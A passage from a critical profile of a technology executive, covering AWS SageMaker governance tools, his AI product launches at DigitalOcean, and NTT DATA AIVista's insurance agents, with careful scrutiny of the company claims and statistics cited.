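The other three tools deal with the organisation around the model. AWS's late-2022 announcement, *New ML Governance Tools for Amazon SageMaker*, starts from the observation that people who build models need different permissions from those who run them.

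With Role Manager, an administrator first picks a type of user, such as a data scientist, and sets the network and encryption rules. The administrator then selects the permitted activities, such as running experiments or managing models. Once the administrator has added any extra policies, checked the result and submitted the form, the tool writes the detailed access rules. The bank could let its data scientists train a loan model but not deploy it. This protects the bank from an unauthorised change, but not from a bad model that an authorised person approves.

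Model Cards replace the emails and scattered documents in which companies often kept information about their models. SageMaker fills in the technical details of models trained there, such as the training data and the computing environment. Staff add the model's purpose, the uses it is not meant for and test results. A questionnaire guides them, according to the press release carried by wallstreet-online as *AWS Announces Eight New Amazon SageMaker Capabilities*. The bank can export the finished card as a PDF for a regulator.

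Staff also rate each model's risk as low, medium or high. AWS's *Model card FAQs* (2026) points out that failing to identify a cyberattack correctly harms a business more than putting an email in the wrong category. However, the rating is the bank's own opinion, and a team in a hurry has a reason to choose "low".

Model Dashboard puts all of a customer's models on one screen. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Dashboard*, it can show the results of four kinds of monitoring:

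- whether live data still resembles the training data
- whether predictions match what later happened
- whether bias has changed
- whether the model now relies on different facts

A customer sets the limits and gets an alert when a model crosses them. If the bank had accepted a gap of 15 points and set its limit at 20, a rise to 22 could trigger an alert. The most useful entry may be "None", which marks a model that nobody has arranged to monitor. With 12 models, a manager would probably already know about it, but with thousands, an unmonitored one is easy to overlook.

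### The tools in 2026

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, two years after Saha left. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS still maintains it but plans no new features. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists the same closing date for Role Manager and Model Monitor. Its list also includes Ground Truth, the geospatial tools and Studio Lab, a free learning environment, all of which Saha had promoted at re:Invent.

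AWS still documented Model Cards in January 2026, and its documentation for Model Dashboard had no closure notice that July. But the dashboard gets its alerts from Model Monitor, so a new customer presumably gets a list of models without the built-in monitoring that made the list most useful.

AWS's *Clarify availability change* describes the bias measures as "standardized arithmetic" that customers can calculate in their own code. It recommends using SHAP directly and offers free example systems for monitoring. This is a fair description of the mathematics, since DPPL takes two divisions and a subtraction. But leaving the work to customers fits poorly with Saha's argument that a cloud service should supply specialised tools, including bias detection, so that customers would not each have to build their own.

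The example systems also leave much to the customer. According to AWS, one sends an alert by default when more than 30% of the facts a model uses have drifted, and another when more than 5% have. A company that copies them without thinking could end up with two very different standards. AWS recommends another service, Bedrock Evaluations, for testing generative AI, but says it does not replace bias tests for models like the bank's.

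### His record on the risks of AI

At AWS, Saha addressed bias more often than any other risk, and he usually treated it as a technical problem. He said the 2022 course would teach developers to mitigate bias "with scientific methods", and in 2023 he told SiliconANGLE that problems such as bias and toxicity needed to be "eradicated". Scientific methods can reduce a disparity once someone has chosen what to measure. But Saha defined fairness as a system operating equally for everyone, which could mean equal approval rates or equal treatment of people with equal incomes, and he did not say which.

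He also presented facial recognition, one of the most disputed uses of AI, as a way to include people. His example in the 2021 talk was Aella Credit, a lender in sub-Saharan Africa that used Amazon Rekognition to identify applicants without government papers. It had lent to more than 2 million people and very small businesses, many of whom, he said, would otherwise have had no access to credit. That is a real benefit, but he gave no error rates, and a lender that depends on face matching needs to know how often it fails and for whom.

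Saha offered no opinion on regulation in the 2022 re:Invent session or in either of his interviews with Futurum Group that year. In 2021, he mentioned HIPAA, a US law that protects health information, as a rule that a Covid-testing company had to follow.

Saha's public remarks also contain little about deliberate misuse. At re:Invent 2022, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, showed lifelike pictures of people who do not exist and said that his company had made its latest image model safer. When Saha returned to the stage, he predicted that such models would disrupt "all kinds of content generation" but did not discuss faked images.

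Saha did not discuss job losses in that session either. A.K. Karan of the healthcare manufacturer Baxter did, calling it a myth that AI would eliminate jobs. Karan said that Baxter's engineers no longer had to walk round inspecting machines by hand and had become more productive. Saha's remarks on employment concerned a shortage of specialists. In 2021 he cited LinkedIn figures showing that demand for AI and machine learning staff had grown by 74% a year for four years. In 2022 he told Futurum Group that a health insurer had automated almost 90% of its claims processing. He listed the gains as higher productivity, less paper and the freedom to invest in other things, but did not mention what happened to the people who had processed the claims.

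He did not discuss extreme risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI systems, in the 2022 session or the two interviews. His interviewers did not ask about them, and his published remarks from AWS do not show what he thought of them.

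## Leading products at DigitalOcean and a new AI company at NTT DATA

Saha left AWS in June 2024 for DigitalOcean, a much smaller cloud company that sells computing to developers, startups and growing technology businesses. Many of these customers have no specialist to look after their servers. DigitalOcean (2024) announced on 17 June that he had joined as chief product and technology officer, a new post covering product strategy, development, infrastructure and security.

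DigitalOcean's announcement describes his time at AWS in nearly the same words as CRN, so CRN was probably repeating the company and is not separate evidence. DigitalOcean did specify that the billions were annual recurring revenue. This usually means current subscriptions scaled up to a full year, which in a growing business is more than the company has collected. In a later announcement, NTT DATA (2025) dropped "generative" and listed SageMaker first among the products, which fits the history better.

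### AI products for small companies

In July 2023, almost a year before Saha arrived, DigitalOcean paid $111 million for Paperspace, a company that rented out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Korn Ferry therefore overstates his role when it credits him with creating DigitalOcean's AI business. His job was to turn what DigitalOcean had bought into something its ordinary customers could use.

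In October 2024, DigitalOcean released GPU Droplets, which let customers rent one to eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. A Droplet is DigitalOcean's name for a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that works like a separate computer. A startup could pay for a weekend's use to adapt a model, instead of spending tens of thousands of dollars on a processor. The same month, DigitalOcean and the AI company Hugging Face introduced 1-Click Models, which put a freely available model on one of these machines without manual setup.

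The GenAI Platform followed in January 2025, and DigitalOcean later renamed it Gradient. It let customers build AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, without running the model themselves. For example, a small online shop could upload its returns policy. When a customer asked about a damaged lamp, the platform would find the relevant passages and pass them to a model along with the question, so that the model could use the shop's own rules in its answer.

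DigitalOcean also used AI to run its customers' systems. In 2025 Cloudways, its web-hosting business, introduced an assistant that diagnoses faults on a customer's server and suggests repairs, which helps website owners who are not engineers. NTT DATA says that Saha's launches, including "agentic cloud operations and web hosting", significantly improved the speed and quality of product development, but it gives no measurements.

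### Revenue and market value

In its results for the third quarter of 2025, the last before Saha left, DigitalOcean reported that AI revenue had more than doubled year over year for the fifth quarter in a row. Total revenue was about $230 million, up 16%, or about $32 million, from a year earlier. Most of it still came from ordinary cloud services. If the rest of the business did not shrink, AI brought in at most about $63 million, and probably much less.

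Korn Ferry also says that his products contributed to a 30% rise in DigitalOcean's market value, the total price of its shares. It does not give start or end dates for the rise, and both matter because the share price moves so much. Even if the figure is right for his whole time there, it is unremarkable, because the wider market rose by a similar amount. Between 17 June 2024 and 26 November 2025, the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose by about 25% and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, by about 30%.

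DigitalOcean's value rose far more steeply afterwards. The data firm Boardroom Alpha lists it at $18.1 billion, with a one-year shareholder return of 441%, in a company profile shown beside DigitalOcean's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025). The profile dates from after the June 2026 annual meeting, so the year it covers includes at least six months without him. Products he launched may have contributed to that growth, but the share price doesn't show how much was due to his work rather than his successor's or the general demand for AI computing.

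### Resignation and successor

Saha told DigitalOcean on 20 November 2025 that he intended to resign "to pursue other opportunities", and he left on 26 November. DigitalOcean said in a filing that he had no disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices, and reaffirmed its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year. He started at NTT DATA AIVista on 1 December.

Vinay Kumar, a founding member of Oracle's cloud business who had earlier worked on storage at AWS, succeeded Saha. StorageNewsletter's *DigitalOcean Appoints Vinay Kumar as Chief Product and Technology Officer* (2026), an edited press release from January, lists the same four responsibilities for Kumar that Saha had. DigitalOcean wanted him to expand its "AI inference cloud", which provides computing power for running trained models.

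### What AIVista is for

AIVista has its headquarters in Silicon Valley. NTT DATA owns all of it, and the Japanese telecommunications group NTT owns all of NTT DATA. When NTT DATA announced Saha's appointment on 9 December 2025, it said the new company would help NTT businesses launch and expand "AI native" services, which are designed around AI from the start. In *POSITIVELY IMPACTING SOCIETY through RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION*, an NTT DATA advertising feature, Yutaka Sasaki, then NTT DATA's president, said that AIVista develops AI products for NTT DATA to sell around the world.

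A firm like NTT DATA traditionally earns money by assigning people to a client's project, so it needs roughly twice as many people to double its income. It can sell a product to a second client at much lower cost. The research firm IDC calls AIVista a "dedicated productization arm" in the abstract of *NTT DATA AIVista and the Enterprise Agentic Grid*. The Grid is a platform that combines shared controls for AI agents with applications for particular industries.

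NTT's May 2026 strategy put AIVista at the centre of its overseas IT services business, according to 茶山 (2026), in *〈NTTの成長エンジン〉NTTデータG社長が明かす｢AI時代のグローバル戦略｣*, an interview in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. That September, Sasaki's successor, Kazuhiko Nakayama, told more than 200 executives in San Francisco that the company could not keep running its IT business as before. He wanted to invest in assets that bring in recurring income, and said AIVista's platform would help the IT business grow.

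*〈巨人の戦い方〉AIで激変の｢グローバルIT市場｣でNTTデータGが見いだす勝機* (茶山, 2026), in the same magazine, reports that NTT DATA aims to raise its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation from about ¥810 billion in fiscal 2025 to ¥1.2 trillion in fiscal 2030. That increase would be about two thirds of what NTT plans for the whole group. NTT DATA also has a very profitable data-centre business, so the target doesn't show how much it expects from AIVista.

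### AI for Insurance

In July 2026, less than eight months into the job, Saha told Korn Ferry that AIVista had hired its leaders, set a strategy and "started building products with milestones toward production with multiple clients". On 5 August, NTT DATA (2026) launched AI for Insurance, which runs on AIVista's platform. NTT DATA calls it "service-as-software", meaning that the insurer pays for agents that do defined work and NTT DATA manages the technology.

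Suppose a policyholder sends in a form to change who receives a life insurance payment. In the manual process that NTT DATA describes, one employee copies the details from a scan and sorts the request, then another processes it. The work can involve six computer systems. With AIVista, one agent reads the scan, identifies the type of request and gives each piece of information a confidence score. A second agent looks up the policy and checks whether the request is complete and follows the rules. People take over if, for example, a signature is missing or a score is low.

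AIVista also checks each action that an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. George Karypis, AIVista's chief scientist, argues that a model that usually follows the rules isn't good enough for a regulated business. His team therefore uses the model to interpret documents, while fixed rules determine what it may do. If an insurer requires a manager's approval for payments above $10,000, the rules will stop an agent that tries to pay $50,000 without it.

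This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. If the model misreads $50,000 as $5,000, the payment can pass the rules. The form then goes to a person only if the confidence score is low enough.

### The published result

AIVista's only detailed customer result comes from life insurance and annuity administration in North America. NTT DATA describes the customer as one of the region's largest third-party administrators, firms that handle policyholders' requests for insurers. It also says that NTT DATA itself does this work for major insurers, handling nearly 4 million transactions a year. The customer therefore appears to be another part of NTT DATA. If so, its use of AIVista is weaker evidence for the product than an outside company's decision to buy it.

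| | Leading general-purpose models | AIVista |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% to 72% | 98.5% |
| Share of work that could be automated | 70% | 98% |

The gap is impressive, but NTT DATA doesn't name the competing models or the test documents, or say whether those models received the same company rules. If they did not, the test shows that a model needs those rules, which is Saha's main argument, but it doesn't show that a customer needs AIVista to supply them.

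What counts as one correct answer also matters. If 98.5% of transactions are right, 4 million a year would still produce 60,000 errors. If the figure refers to single pieces of information, and a form has ten of them with independent errors, the chance that the whole form is right is

0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86%

About one form in seven would then contain a mistake, although the confidence scores might catch many of them.

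NTT DATA also reports that 25 times fewer documents went to people for review, but the automation figures imply 15 times fewer, since raising the automated share from 70% to 98% cuts the rest from 30% to 2%. The company does not explain the difference, though the two claims may measure different things.

It estimates savings of $7 million a year from a partial rollout in 2026. If all the savings came from the work of the 30-person team that copied and sorted the documents, they would exceed $230,000 per person. Some presumably come from elsewhere, such as the 2,500 staff who process the requests or the cost of correcting errors. The estimate does not show that NTT DATA has saved the money.

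There is little sign of outside customers. NTT DATA's press release for the launch quotes the chief information officer of the insurer MSIG USA, who says AI can help insurers spot high-risk claims sooner but doesn't say his company uses the product. In the release, NTT DATA also promises deployment three times as fast but gives no baseline.

### The last mile

In the Korn Ferry interview, Saha attributed failed AI projects to a lack of company-specific knowledge. In his example, two graduates with similar educations join JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, and after a year they work differently because each has learned one bank's procedures, controls, customers and priorities. A general-purpose model has learned only public information. Saha calls the knowledge it lacks "last mile" knowledge and says a company has to capture it in a form that models and agents can use.

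At AWS he had blamed a lack of standard tools for demos that could not be repeated. Now he emphasized the differences between companies more. The two arguments are compatible, and AIVista tries to combine them by using the same platform for every insurer and adding each insurer's rules.

His example is persuasive because much of a company's knowledge is unwritten. The administrator's staff had written down the rules for only three of more than 70 types of transaction. Even a very capable model cannot look up a rule that exists only in an employee's head. But writing down the other rules is largely a job for people who know the business, and a company could do it without buying a platform.

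Saha also told Korn Ferry that, besides filling gaps in their knowledge, companies need good data, expertise in their industry, a clear use for the AI and help for staff in changing how they work. He thinks the first project should be small enough to finish but substantial enough for the company to learn from it.

### How many pilots fail

Saha supported his case by asking what was wrong if "80 percent or 95 percent" of AI pilots, or small trials, never produced value in regular use. He named no study, but the higher figure almost certainly comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report became famous for finding that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI.

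The NANDA researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. For AI tools built for a particular business task, they reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was

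5 / 20 = 25%

By this count, 75% of organisations with a pilot had failed to get a tool into production. That is still a poor record, but the difference between a one in four chance of success and a one in twenty chance matters to a company deciding whether to run a pilot. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT did much better, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting they had deployed one.

The sample was small, and people who answer surveys at conferences do not represent all companies. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had a stake in the subject. Still, its explanation supports Saha, since it found that many tools failed because they did not learn from feedback or fit the way a company worked. It also found that projects with outside partners succeeded about twice as often as those companies built alone. This finding favors NTT DATA, although companies that hire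 a partner may also have larger budgets or clearer plans.

The 80% figure probably comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed*. RAND wrote that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, but did not measure the rate itself. It interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about the causes, and they most often said that business leaders misunderstood or failed to explain what problem the AI should solve. Engineers may be inclined to blame managers, but if they are right, many projects go wrong before anyone needs last-mile knowledge.

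Similarly, NTT DATA's *Insurtech Global Outlook 2026* reports that only 22% of insurers had scaled AI to production. The other 78% may include some that never tried, so that figure isn't a failure rate for pilots either.

### The 15 percent

Korn Ferry also asked Saha about a finding in NTT DATA's own *2026 Global AI Report* that only 15% of firms are positioned to be AI leaders. He said that AI in large companies is hard, but did not explain how the report defined a leader. The 15% figure depends on that definition, since a stricter one would produce fewer leaders from the same data.

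NTT DATA has also cited the report carelessly. In its article on the insurance product, it says that 86.7% of "insurance AI leaders" support using AI in work away from customers, but in the press release it gives 86% as the share of insurers in general. If leaders are a small minority, these are very different groups.

NTT DATA sells help with the problem that all these figures describe, and more companies will want that help from AIVista if they believe they are failing or falling behind. Saha could still be right about the problem, but the 15% figure would be more convincing if it came from someone with nothing to sell.

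### Eighteen to 24 months

Saha warned that companies that do not get serious about AI within 18 to 24 months risk being left behind. Counting from the interview, the deadline falls between January and July 2028. His reason was that AI had been doubling "roughly every six months", so that in 24 months it could become about 10 times better. But 24 months contain four such doublings:

2^(24/6) = 2⁴ = 16

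A tenfold gain in two years would need a doubling time of a little over seven months. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months, which gives a gain of almost 11 times in two years. Saha may have had something like this in mind, since he said "roughly" and did not give an exact figure.

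More importantly, he did not say what was doubling. A model that can handle tasks ten times as long does not necessarily make an insurer ten times as productive, especially if the insurer has not written down its rules.

Fast progress also gives companies a reason to wait, because next year's model may do cheaply what this year's can do only with expensive engineering. Saha's advice is strongest for work that will stay useful with any model, such as recording a company's rules, cleaning its data and training its staff. It is weaker for software that compensates for the faults of current models. NTT DATA says its insurance product can switch between models, which would reduce this risk, though the customer would still depend on NTT DATA.

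### People and possible harms

"AI is ultimately a people thing," Saha told Korn Ferry. He said it changes how companies and employees work and what the workforce looks like, and he listed change management, or preparing staff for new ways of working, among the main requirements for success. He expected AI to be a far bigger change than cloud computing, which had improved existing technology. He put the opportunity at 100 times greater but did not say how he reached that figure.

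In April 2026 Saha was a guest on Catalyst, a podcast from NTT DATA's own digital consultancy. According to the publisher's description in Launch by NTT DATA's *Where technology, business and people intersect* (2026), he argued that inventors need to understand technology, business and people together. The description also questions whether a "flood of AI-generated everything" will do more good than harm, but does not attribute that doubt to Saha.

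In the Korn Ferry interview, Saha stressed the danger of companies moving too slowly and did not discuss job losses, bias or misuse. Of these, job losses are the most immediate for AIVista, whose agents took over the copying and sorting that 30 people had done by hand. NTT DATA says that its product amplifies human expertise rather than replacing it and that professionals now concentrate on exceptions and sensitive decisions, but it does not say how many of the 30 still have a job there.
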